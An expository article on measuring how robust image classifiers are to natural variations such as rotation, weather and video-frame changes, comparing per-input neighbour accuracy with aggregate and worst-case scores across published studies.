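# Measuring how robust neural classifiers are to natural input variation, input by input and in aggregate

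## Background: accuracy on an input and accuracy around it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "bird" or "dog". Its robustness is the extent to which the label stays correct when the picture changes but its subject doesn't, such as when the camera tilts, the light fades or fog drifts in. *Understanding Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks under Natural Variations* (Zhong, Tian and Ray, 2020) gives an example with two photographs of birds. A well-trained neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers adjusted during training) labels both photographs correctly. When Zhong and colleagues rotate each photograph by the same three angles, the network labels the copies of the first bird "airplane", "cat" and "dog", but labels every copy of the second "bird". Over a larger sample of varied copies,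 it correctly labels 49% of those of the first bird and 100% of those of the second.

Test accuracy, the usual measure of a classifier, does not distinguish between these two birds, because each counts as one correct answer. Developers train a classifier on correctly labelled images and hold back a separate test set. Test accuracy is the share of the test set that the trained classifier labels correctly. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs that includes birds among its ten classes, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The three networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on it reached test accuracies between 89% and 91%.

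For a classifier f and n test images x₁ to xₙ with correct labels y₁ to yₙ, test accuracy is the number of images for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, divided by n. It depends only on the classifier's outputs on those n images, so changing its outputs on every other possible image, including images that differ from a test image by a single pixel, would not affect it. Test accuracy estimates the chance of a correct label on a new image from the same source as the test set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) presents this quantity alongside several measures of robustness. If the source consists of clear, upright photographs, performance on tilted and foggy ones barely affects that chance.

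A classifier that labels an image correctly can still mislabel images very close to it. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) spelled out the natural assumption that this would not happen and found that it fails. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they could find a version that a person could barely tell from the original but that the network mislabelled. Yet the same networks did well on test images. To explain this, Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that the failures are extremely rare, so that a test set almost never contains one, but lie close to virtually every test image, much as the rational numbers lie close to every number on the line. They added that they did not know how often such failures occur.

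### Neighbours, and what one can ask about them

A neighbour is a varied version of an input that should keep the input's label. A neighbourhood consists of all the neighbours allowed for one input, together with a rule for how often each comes up. For the bird photographs, Zhong and colleagues rotated each image by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted it by up to 3 pixels horizontally and vertically, choosing the values at random. The angle can take any value in its range, so each photograph has infinitely many neighbours and a test can only sample them.

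The difficulty of a neighbourhood depends on how likely each variation is, as well as on the range of variations. A neighbourhood in which most tilts are slight is easier to classify than one in which every angle up to 30 degrees is equally likely, though both contain the same pictures. These probabilities may also depend on the input. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) distinguishes disturbances that follow the same distribution for every input from those whose distribution varies with the input.

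One can ask whether a classifier fails anywhere in a neighbourhood, or how often it fails there. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) sets out both questions. A single misclassified neighbour is enough to answer yes to the first. The answer to the second is a proportion, which the observed share of failures approaches as one draws more neighbours independently. Neighbour accuracy, the share of an input's neighbours that the classifier labels correctly, addresses the second question.

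The two answers can differ widely. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network's test accuracy was 99.31%, and it fell to 94.23% when they rotated and shifted each test digit at random, within the same limits as for the birds. They then tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, 775 in all. The network labelled all 775 versions correctly for only 26.02% of the digits. A random rotation and shift seldom caused an error, but almost three quarters of the digits had at least one version that the network got wrong.

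Which answer one needs depends on what could go wrong. Zhao argues that searching for any failure at all suits security, where an attacker will look for one, and that in benign settings it is enough to keep the proportion of failures below an acceptable level. This seems right, but the second claim depends heavily on how neighbours are drawn. A proportion calculated for slight tilts is of little use if the camera shakes violently. Where one error could kill someone, an engineer may also want to know whether any failure exists, even without an attacker.

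Papers also differ on what counts as a failure. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) counts a neighbour as a failure when its predicted label differs from the correct one, whereas Zhao compares the predicted label with the classifier's prediction on the original. The two definitions agree when the classifier labels the original correctly. If it labels a photograph of a bird "airplane" and repeats the mistake on every neighbour, Zhao's definition counts no failures, although every prediction is wrong. Neighbour accuracy uses the correct label, so it would be zero for that photograph.

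### Natural variation, adversarial perturbation and the norm ball

Natural variation is any change to an input that can arise without an attacker, such as rotation, shift, rain or fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also include blur from a moving camera, frost on a lens, changes in daylight and image compression artifacts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) expresses such a change as x′ = G(x, δ), where x is the original image, G is a model of some natural change, and δ controls how much of the change to apply. If x is a street in sunshine and G models snowfall, x′ is the same street in snow. Often δ contains only a few numbers. For example, an angle and two shifts describe every neighbour of the birds.

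An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by searching for one that makes the classifier fail. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes such changes as small but intentionally worst-case. The search usually adjusts pixel values directly and can adjust each one separately. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so there are 3,072 values to adjust.

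The search has to be limited to images close to the original, because otherwise it could return a different picture. The usual limit is a norm ball. A norm measures the size of a change, and a norm ball contains every image x′ within a fixed radius γ of the original x, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ γ. For example, a strip of three grey pixels might have the values 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Under the maximum norm, written L∞, distance is the largest change to any single pixel. A ball of radius 2 then lets the first pixel range from 98 to 102, the second from 148 to 152 and the third from 198 to 202, which gives 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strips with whole-number values. Under the L₂ norm, distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a ball of radius 2 contains only 33 of those strips. It excludes the strip 102, 152, 200, for instance, which is about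 2.83 from the original.

Shifting the original strip one pixel to the right and filling the gap with black gives 0, 100, 150. The three pixels change by 100, 50 and 50, so the shifted strip is at a distance of 100 from the original under the maximum norm. This is far outside a ball of radius 2, though a viewer would see much the same pattern one pixel over. Engstrom and colleagues note more generally that two images look alike if they are close enough in a norm, but can also look alike when they are far apart. Even a thorough test within a small norm ball therefore leaves out most rotations and shifts.

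Test accuracy is also a poor guide to how a network behaves inside the ball. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. Their test accuracies were nearly the same, with a mean of 99.468% and a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no image in a norm ball changes the network's label, on 100 test digits for each network. At a maximum-norm radius of 0.007, it succeeded for 54.3% of the digits on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points, a spread that no one would have expected from the test accuracies. The verifier had five minutes per digit, and a digit without a proof may still be safe, so part of this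 spread could reflect how hard each network is to analyse.

An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary noise more in how it is chosen than in how large it is. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in one of their small networks. Perturbations they had searched for, with an average size of only 0.065, made the same network misclassify every digit.

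Goodfellow and colleagues explain the difference with a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are n pixel values, the weights have average size m, and each pixel value can change by at most ε. If every value changes by the full ε, with the same sign as its weight, the effects add up and the total moves by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image and a change of one brightness level in 255, that is about 12m. If the signs are random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and with weights of similar size the total typically moves by around εm√n, or 0.2m. Choosing the signs deliberately therefore moves the total about 55 times as far. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in a similar way. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large network of the time,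 gave to a photograph by altering pixel values by no more than the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file.

Natural variation can cause failures even when nobody searches for an input change that will cause them. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) reports that applying the same one-pixel shift to every image, a change too slight for a person to notice, fooled networks of that period about 30% of the time.

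Larger models still have this problem. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) simulated a slight camera movement and found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change the representations of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2, which were trained on very large image collections. A representation is the list of numbers a model uses to describe an image, and a label comes from it. The representation can change without changing the label, so the 40% and the earlier 30% measure different things and do not show a trend.

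### Local and aggregate scores

A local score describes the classifier on one input and its neighbourhood, like the 0.49 and the 1 for the two birds. An aggregate score describes the classifier over a whole dataset, like test accuracy or the 94.23% and 26.02% for the rotated digits. Hendrycks and Dietterich propose another aggregate score, corruption robustness, which is the classifier's accuracy over the test distribution under corruptions such as fog, snow and blur, averaged over corruption types and weighted by how often each occurs. Zhao describes an aggregate score that averages the local scores over all the inputs the classifier may receive.

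An average of this kind discards the differences between inputs. The two birds have a mean neighbour accuracy of 0.745, but the classifier is reliable around one and correct only about half the time around the other. Two photographs that each had a neighbour accuracy of 0.745 would have the same mean, though the classifier would be moderately unreliable around both. The aggregate may be enough for choosing between two classifiers for the same job, but deciding whether to trust the label on one particular photograph requires the local score.

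Zhong and colleagues compare estimating a classifier's robustness across all its test data to estimating how buggy a program is without finding the bugs. They aim to find the classifier's equivalent of bugs by identifying weak inputs, those whose neighbour accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, and these turn out to be common. A programmer looks for a bug in the text of the program, but the inner workings of a neural network are largely impossible to interpret, so Zhong and colleagues look for weakness among the inputs instead. From a weak input, a developer learns that the network may be unreliable on one picture and others near it, but not what to change in the network. They leave that repair to robust training methods, which they liken to bug fixing.

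## Choosing the neighbourhood: which variations count and whether the label survives

To define an input's neighbourhood, an evaluator chooses a family of changes (such as rotation or fog), a range that limits their size, and a distribution that sets how often each one occurs. A different choice can move an input across the threshold for counting as weak, even if the classifier stays the same. The original label must also be correct for every neighbour, because otherwise a sensible prediction may count as an error.

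### Family, range and distribution

Rotation combined with shift is an easy family to write down. Engstrom and colleagues put the origin at the centre of the picture and move the pixel at position (u, v) to a new position (u′, v′):

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

Here θ is the angle, and δu and δv are the horizontal and vertical shifts in pixels. With a 30-degree angle and a 3-pixel horizontal shift, the pixel at (10, 0) moves to about (11.7, 5). Most pixels land between grid positions, so the program fills each position in the new picture with a weighted average of nearby pixels, which blurs the picture slightly.

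The common range, used for the birds and the digits, includes shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. Engstrom and colleagues limited shifts to 24 pixels for photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, which they used at 299 pixels across. For their random tests, they drew the angle and both shifts uniformly from the allowed range. They chose the limits to keep the pictures looking similar to the originals, so the limits don't necessarily reflect how far a camera tilts in use.

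Suppose that a classifier labels photograph A correctly at every angle up to 15 degrees and wrongly beyond that. It labels photograph B wrongly between 5 and 10 degrees in either direction, and correctly at all other angles. Their neighbour accuracies under four rules for drawing the angle would be:

| Rule for drawing the angle | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, up to 10 degrees either way | 1.00 | 0.50 |
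| Uniform, up to 30 degrees either way | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Uniform, up to 45 degrees either way | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, cut off at 30 | 0.87 | 0.70 |

With a threshold of 0.75, A is weak and B is not under the common 30-degree rule. The bell curve covers the same angles but makes slight tilts more likely, so under it B is weak and A is not.

Photograph B also scores better as the range grows. Real networks can behave this way. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which ImageNet classifiers failed on 50 photographs, the failures lay in separate bands with correct predictions between them. A wider range is therefore not always a harder test if the score is a proportion. However, widening the range cannot raise worst-case accuracy, because the wider range includes every neighbour in the narrower one.

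A uniform distribution is often a convenient default. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) assumes one and points out that heavy snow may matter less for autonomous cars in the tropics than elsewhere. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a tester might want to give heavy snow more weight for a network meant for arctic use. Neither paper estimates how often each condition occurs in a real place. Without such an estimate, we can use neighbour accuracy to compare two networks under the same rule, but not to predict how often either will fail in use.

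### Rotation and the edge of the frame

Rotating a square image by 30 degrees pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves about 15% of the frame empty. Engstrom and colleagues fill the empty areas with black, whereas a tilted camera would have recorded more of the scene there. The missing corners or the black triangles could cause an error that has little to do with rotation.

To test whether the errors came from content lost at the edges, Engstrom and colleagues trained and tested networks on pictures with a black margin wide enough to keep everything inside the frame. Random rotations and shifts still cut accuracy from 91.81% to 70.23% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 46.59% on ImageNet, so cropping can't explain most of the errors.

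Rotating or shifting an image leaves gaps at its edges, and measured robustness depends on how those gaps are filled. When Engstrom and colleagues filled them with a mirror image of the nearby picture instead of black, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under random rotations and shifts rose from 60.76% to 66.42%. The effect was larger for networks trained on rotated and shifted images. A network trained with black gaps labelled every tested version correctly for 59.87% of the images when the gaps were black, but for only 40.55% when they were mirrored. A network trained with mirrored gaps did better on mirrored gaps (53.95%) than on black ones (41.46%).

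These networks had apparently learned to cope with one kind of border as well as with rotation. A difference of almost 20 points is large enough to mislead anyone comparing two networks trained with different fills. A developer whose photographs are larger than the classifier needs can avoid the problem by rotating each photograph before cropping it to the centre.

### Synthetic weather and the limits of recognition

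Software can also add weather or camera faults to an existing photograph. To test networks that steer a car, Zhong and colleagues used Automold to add heavy rain to half of each image's neighbours and fog to the other half. ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built from ImageNet, applies each corruption at five preset strengths. The tester knows exactly what changed and can make the same change to any photograph. However, how realistic the result looks depends on the program, and added rain typically leaves the road dry and the other cars' headlights off.

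The strength setting is also a poor measure of how much a picture has changed for a viewer. Hu and colleagues explain that brightening an already bright photograph makes its objects harder to see, while the same setting can make a dark photograph clearer. A fixed range of settings therefore gives some photographs much harder neighbourhoods than others.

The whole method relies on a transformed image keeping its label. Zhong and colleagues state this assumption and describe it as standard in the literature. It is reasonable for a bird tilted by 30 degrees, but it fails for a handwritten 6 turned upside down, which becomes a 9, and for a car completely hidden by fog. Even a change that is small in pixel terms can break it. *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) gives the example of a small perturbation that adds a recognisable parachute to a photograph, which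 makes "parachute" a defensible answer.

Hu and colleagues set the range by experiment. They start from visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the original image's visual information remains in the altered version. Subtracting it from 1 gives the visual change, which runs from 0 (no loss) to 1 (complete loss). They set the visual change to 0 when an alteration is invisible or improves the picture. This puts frost, blur and noise on a common scale that does not depend on the settings of the programs that produce them.

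Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people photographs for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each one contained a car. For each of eight kinds of change, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then grouped the answers by the amount of visual change and looked for the point where accuracy fell significantly below accuracy on the originals.

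The limits varied with the kind of change. People tolerated a visual change of up to 0.98 from defocus blur and 0.84 from frost, but only 0.48 from colour jitter, which alters colours at random. In a second experiment with the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61. A range that suits one dataset may therefore not suit another, even for the same kind of change.

ImageNet-C matches these limits poorly. Its brightness changes go beyond what people tolerated, so some of the errors it records may be ones people would make too. Its frost, defocus blur and Gaussian noise don't go far enough, so the benchmark leaves out neighbours that people could still recognise. The mismatch affected comparisons between networks. Hu and colleagues compared seven networks on CIFAR-10 images with JPEG compression, and the one that ranked first on the existing benchmark ranked fifth when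 they measured how much accuracy it lost within the range people tolerated. None of the 13 networks in the study met the full requirement of being at least as accurate within that range as on the original images, with 95% confidence.

I would be cautious about reading these limits as a guarantee for each neighbour.

These limits are averages over many pictures and people, so a particular photograph could become unrecognisable well below them. The task was also easy, and telling two species of bird apart might require detail that much less frost would destroy. Shen and colleagues note that the measure works only for changes to pixel values, such as noise and blur, and that geometric changes would need a different one. No such experiment supports the 30-degree range for rotation, which remains a matter of judgement.

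Shen and colleagues use no cut-off. In a larger experiment with 7,718 participants, 14 corruptions and 16 object categories, they covered the full range from an untouched picture to one with no visual information left. Their score is the area under the accuracy curve, ∫₀¹ a(v) dv, where a(v) is accuracy at visual change v. This gives every degree of visible change equal weight. Sampling the program's setting uniformly would not, since most settings might produce faint changes, or most might produce severe ones.

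At the far end of this range the label no longer applies, so Shen and colleagues measure each network against people rather than against perfect accuracy. They take the area by which the human curve lies above the network's, divide it by the whole area under the human curve, and subtract the result from 1. This score doesn't penalise a network for failing where people also fail. No network they tested matched people over the whole range.

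### Neighbouring video frames

Videos supply neighbours without simulation. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one random frame from each of several thousand videos as the anchor. Their candidate neighbours were up to ten frames before it and ten after, which is about 0.3 seconds each way at a typical frame rate. They drew the videos from two existing collections, ImageNet-Vid and YouTube-BB, to build the test sets ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.

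Adjacent frames can look different if the camera swings or the animal turns its head, so four expert annotators reviewed 71,660 pairs, each with an anchor and one nearby frame. They checked that both frames had the correct label. They rejected a pair if the position, background or blur changed significantly, or if a distinctive feature, such as a dog's face, was visible in only one frame. They saw one pair at a time, since people can miss large changes when they watch a sequence. All the annotators then reviewed the doubtful and rejected pairs together, and kept a frame only if a strict majority judged it similar to the anchor.

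The review removed 19% of the pairs, leaving 3,139 anchors (1,109 in ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 2,030 in YTBB-Robust) with a median of 20 similar frames each. The annotators also had to update the labels of 41% of the anchors they kept from YouTube-BB, which gives only one label per frame even when several objects are visible.

Shankar and colleagues score a classifier with a measure called pm-k, short for "plus or minus k frames". For n anchors aᵢ with labels yᵢ, let Nₖ(aᵢ) be the similar frames at most k frames away. Then

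pm-k accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over b in Nₖ(aᵢ) of 1[f(b) = yᵢ]

where 1[f(b) = yᵢ] is 1 if the classifier f labels frame b correctly and 0 if it does not. The minimum picks out the worst frame, so one error among 20 frames is enough for an anchor to score 0. This makes pm-k a form of worst-case accuracy, with a short list of real frames as the neighbourhood.

Across 45 classifiers, the median drop from accuracy on the anchors to pm-10 accuracy was 16 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 10 points on YTBB-Robust. Further training on video frames raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the drop. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy on the anchors from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop barely changed, from 15.0 points to 15.1. On YTBB-Robust, the drop shrank from 13.2 points to 9.4. Training on images with added noise, blur or compression did not help substantially on either set.

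Because pm-k scores each anchor by its worst frame, a single bad neighbour can spoil the score, and such frames could account for the drops in accuracy. Shankar and colleagues tested this by scoring their most accurate network with and without the review. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, the review reduced the network's drop from 16.2 points to 14.4 (or 14.6, subtracting the published accuracies). On YTBB-Robust, it reduced the drop from 10.0 points to 8.9 (or 8.2 by subtraction). Bad frames thus account for some of the drop, but most of it remains on frames that people judged to be similar and correctly labelled.

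Video compression is another possible cause of the drop, since many frames are stored only as differences from other frames. Leaving out one common type of compressed frame reduced the same network's drop on ImageNet-Vid-Robust from 14.6 points to 10.2. Shankar and colleagues conclude that compression is not a significant cause. The evidence for this seems weaker than for the label check, because 4.4 points is a fair share of the drop. But removing frames also leaves fewer chances to find an error, which would shrink the drop even if compression did no harm.

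The scoring method matters at least as much as the choice of frames. Shankar and colleagues cite concurrent work by Gu and colleagues, who also used YouTube-BB and found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. Gu and colleagues tested a frame exactly k steps from one that the classifier had labelled correctly, while pm-k searches all the frames in between. A classifier that errs on a different frame in each video therefore scores well on Gu and colleagues' measure but badly on pm-k.

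Video frames provide realistic variation, but the tester can't choose what changes between two frames or tell whether an error came from motion, blur or lighting. Each anchor has only about 20 neighbours, which closely resemble one another, and slower changes such as fog rolling in don't happen within a third of a second. The time covered also varies because the ImageNet-Vid videos run at anything from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames can cover more than a second or less than a fifth of one.

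### Generated neighbours

Image generators can potentially make realistic changes that the tester can still control. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a text description. For each combination of object class and change, the researchers trained a small set of extra weights that shifts the picture towards that change, such as heavy snow. Multiplying these weights by a number s controls how much snow appears. They applied the weights only during the last 75% of the steps, after the overall layout had formed, so that the object would keep its shape.

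The benchmark has 192,168 images from 100 ImageNet classes and covers 14 kinds of change, six of weather and eight of style, such as cartoon and tattoo. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on it. The classifiers' ranking sometimes depended on the severity of the change. For the painting style, one network did better than its rivals at low severity and worse at high severity, so a test at a single severity would have shown only one of these results.

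A generator can also produce an image that no longer shows the labelled object. To find out how often this happens, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 snow and cartoon images, set aside the clear cases automatically, and had two people label each of the roughly 2,700 hard ones. They discarded an image if either person said it no longer showed the class. They then used these labels to test automatic filters, because they could not check the whole benchmark by hand.

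One existing kind of filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a description. It removed 90% of the images that had lost their class, but also 36% of the good ones. The good images it removed were mostly difficult ones, so the filter made classifiers look more robust than they were. Dünkel and colleagues combined text matching with two measures of similarity to the unaltered picture, and removed an image if it failed at least two of four tests. This removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones, with an overall accuracy of 88%, against 65% for the CLIP filter. When people checked 300 images from the finished benchmark, they found three (1%) that did not show the class.

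Worst-case scores need much stricter label checks than averages do. If 1% of neighbours no longer match their original label, mean neighbour accuracy shifts by at most one percentage point. But if each neighbour independently has a 1% chance of such a mismatch, a set of 20 has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a worst-case score could count every such set as a failure.

A variation can leave the original label correct but make another one reasonable too. Many classifiers failed abruptly on cartoon images at a certain severity, and Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may have chosen "comic book", an ImageNet class that arguably also fits a cartoon of a dog.

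Realism is harder to establish. Dünkel and colleagues trained a classifier on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on generated rain, snow and fog. Its accuracy stayed near 95% at low and moderate severity and began to fall at higher settings, but remained above the 68.4% it scored on real photographs of bad weather. They attribute the gap to other flaws in the real photographs, such as noise and low image quality. That is plausible, but the comparison can't rule out that the generated weather is milder than real weather. They also acknowledge that the generator may change other things along with the weather, so snow may not be the cause of an error on a snowy picture.

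Checks published in 2026 show that generated variations still cannot be assumed to preserve the label. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) describes a manual check of 100 pairs of generated images, each meant to differ by one step of a single change. In 18 pairs, the change had gone wrong or something else about the object had also changed. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compares three generative editors on tasks such as swapping a photograph's background. A vision-language model checked that the main object and its class were unchanged, and further tests checked the edit itself and whether the object was intact. The best editor produced a usable result only 38.8% of the time on average. Discarding the rest protects the labels, but it may also limit the neighbourhood to changes the editor makes reliably.

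Automatic checks can also approve failed edits. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) created pairs of images in which a generator was supposed to alter particular objects or attributes. In one dataset, a classifier approved 2,504 pairs, but human reviewers then rejected 903 of them (36.1%), mostly because the generator had not fully removed the object. These edits were meant to change a label, not preserve it, but the same kind of check could miss a failed edit in a robustness test.

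The problem is worst among the neighbours that a classifier gets wrong, because images that have lost their label tend to be counted as errors. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) examines only generated images that changed a classifier's answer. Two people judged whether each image was still a valid example of its class. For handwritten digits, only 11 of 25 were judged valid when the generator ran without restriction, so more than half of the apparent failures were not clearly classifier errors. Keeping the generator closer to typical digits raised the valid share to 80% but narrowed the range of variation.

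A tester with little time for manual checks should therefore look at the failures first. This takes much less work than reviewing every neighbour, as Shankar and colleagues did, but it introduces its own bias, because any neighbour that lost its label without changing the classifier's answer stays in the set and still counts as correct.

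## Scoring one input by sampling its neighbours

Neighbour accuracy is the probability that a classifier labels a randomly drawn neighbour correctly. For a classifier f and an input x with correct label y, it is

A(x) = P[f(x′) = y] = E[1[f(x′) = y]]

Here x′ is a neighbour of x, drawn according to the neighbourhood's rule. The indicator 1[f(x′) = y] is 1 when the label is correct and 0 when it is not, and the expectation E is its average over the whole neighbourhood. To estimate A(x), an evaluator draws m neighbours, x′₁ to x′ₘ, and takes the share that the classifier labels correctly:

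Â(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ 1[f(x′ⱼ) = y]

A(x) is fixed once the classifier, the input and the neighbourhood are fixed. The estimate Â(x) changes from one sample to the next.

Zhong and colleagues call the score "neighbor accuracy" and count the original image along with its neighbours. In their example, a network labels the original and four of its five neighbours correctly, so it scores 5/6, or 83.3%. Without the original, it would score 80%. The difference shrinks as the sample grows. If a network labels the original and, on average, 75% of the neighbours correctly, counting the original raises the expected score from 75% to 76.6% with 15 neighbours and to 75.5% with 50. When an angle can take any value in a range, the original has zero weight in A(x), so the calculations below leave it out.

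### Probabilistic robustness and average-case robustness

Other researchers arrived at nearly the same score under different names. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) gave an early formal definition in terms of failure. It uses a distribution over inputs and a function s that is zero or more whenever the network fails. For a classifier, s is the highest score the network gives to any class other than its original prediction, minus the score it gives to the original prediction, so s is zero or more when another class scores at least as high. The failure probability is the probability that s(x′) ≥ 0 for an input x′ drawn from the distribution, and one minus that is what later papers call probabilistic robustness.

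Webb and colleagues wanted a measure that stays informative for imperfect networks, since a network that recognises objects in a self-driving car's path, for example, will almost certainly fail on some input. They also let the distribution give more weight to inputs where failure would do more damage. This is reasonable for measuring risk, but the result is then no longer the share of neighbours that fail in practice.

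*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a classifier keeps its prediction when random noise is added to the input. The paper compares two points, A and B, that the classifier labels correctly. The classifier also labels 99% of the region around A correctly, but only 1% of the region around B. A worst-case test treats the two points alike because each has an error nearby, even though almost any random change to B would cause an error.

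The noise in this definition is Gaussian, with each pixel value changed independently with standard deviation σ. If an image has d pixel values and d is large, nearly all its noisy copies lie at a distance of about σ√d from it. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that distance is about 5.5 when σ = 0.1. In effect, the score describes a thin shell around the image rather than the whole region inside it.

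Most work on probabilistic robustness also uses pixel noise. Of the 15 estimation methods that Zhao lists, 12 apply noise within a norm ball, two apply changes such as rotation, and one alters the text given to an image generator. The definition works for any change with a known distribution. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* applies it to blur, brightness and staining in images of bowel tissue. One network labelled 90.68% of the unaltered images correctly, but its probabilistic robustness under motion blur was 40.20%.

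Even a probability of exactly 1 would not prove that no failure exists. Szegedy and colleagues suspected that failures are spread among images as rational numbers are among the real numbers. If so, a random draw has zero probability of hitting a failure.

Since evaluators rarely know the true distribution of changes, *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* proposes taking the lowest score over a set of possible distributions. If the set consists of the four rules for drawing an angle in the previous section's table, photograph A scores 0.33 and photograph B scores 0.50. Adding distributions can lower the score but never raise it. If the set includes distributions that put all their weight on a single neighbour, any input with even one failure scores 0, and the average over a dataset becomes worst-case accuracy. Evaluators don't have to commit to one distribution with this approach, but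 they still have to decide which ones are plausible.

### The correct label or the original prediction

Average-case robustness compares each neighbour's label with the classifier's prediction on the original, as do the definitions of Webb and colleagues and of Zhao, whereas neighbour accuracy uses the correct label. The choice matters only when the classifier gets the original wrong, as it does with the last two of these three photographs of birds:

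| Label given to the original | Labels given to 100 neighbours | Score by the correct label | Score by the original prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 90 bird, 10 airplane | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Airplane | 100 airplane | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Airplane | 80 bird, 20 airplane | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The classifier gets the third photograph wrong but recognises the bird in most of the photograph's neighbours. Scoring by agreement with the original prediction penalises the classifier for the 80 neighbours it got right.

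Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for comparing training methods, use the correct label and also exclude every input that the classifier gets wrong. They argue that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness, and they corrected an earlier group's code that had included such inputs. The exclusion isn't needed to keep the second photograph from scoring 1.00, because the correct-label rule already gives it 0. It also discards the third photograph, which the classifier gets wrong even though it gets most of the neighbours right.

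Consistency compares the predictions on neighbours with the original prediction, so an engineer can measure it without knowing the correct label, including on images that arrive while a system is running. Neighbour accuracy requires labelled images, but it is the better measure where labels are available, because a consistent prediction may still be wrong.

A classifier's confidence can also affect what counts as a failure. *RoMA* (2021) counts a changed label as a failure only if the classifier's confidence in the new label reaches a chosen level. If that level is 60%, a neighbour whose label changes to "airplane" with 55% confidence is not counted as a failure. This makes sense for a system that ignores uncertain predictions, but it would hide real errors in a system that acts on every prediction.

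### The weak-input threshold

Zhong and colleagues use two thresholds for calling an input weak, 0.75 and 0.50. The 0.50 threshold has a natural interpretation, because if the classifier labels more than half of the neighbours correctly, a majority vote among them gives the correct label. The 0.75 threshold has no such interpretation, and another evaluator could reasonably choose 0.70 or 0.90.

A threshold is useful when someone has to make a decision, such as whether to send a photograph to a person for checking, but it discards most of the information in the score. At a threshold of 0.75, inputs that score 0.74 and 0.02 are both classed as weak, while one that scores 0.76 is not. With 50 neighbours, 0.74 and 0.76 correspond to 37 and 38 correct labels, so one label can change whether an input is classed as weak.

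Medical statisticians have long objected to this practice. In *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, Altman and Royston (2006) point out that statistical analysis does not need labels such as "hypertensive", though they help doctors treat patients. *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)* adds that splitting a measurement into two categories loses more information than splitting it into several, and that results can change with the cutpoint. These points also apply to neighbour accuracy. An evaluator can store the full score for every input and apply a threshold only when a decision requires one. Fixing the threshold before seeing the results also helps, because choosing the one that makes a classifier or detection tool look best would bias the comparison.

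### Drawing the sample

To estimate the neighbour accuracy of one labelled photograph, an evaluator can follow these steps:

1. Write down the family of changes, the range and the distribution, such as the rotations and shifts used for the birds.
2. Decide how many neighbours to draw, based on how much error is acceptable.
3. Draw a separate angle, horizontal shift and vertical shift for each neighbour, without regard to earlier draws.
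4. Apply each set of values to the original photograph. Transforming the previous neighbour instead would build up blur and make successive neighbours depend on one another.
5. Run the classifier on each neighbour and record whether the label is correct, along with the values used, so that anyone can recreate a failure.
6. Divide the number of correct labels by the number of neighbours, and report the result with a confidence interval.

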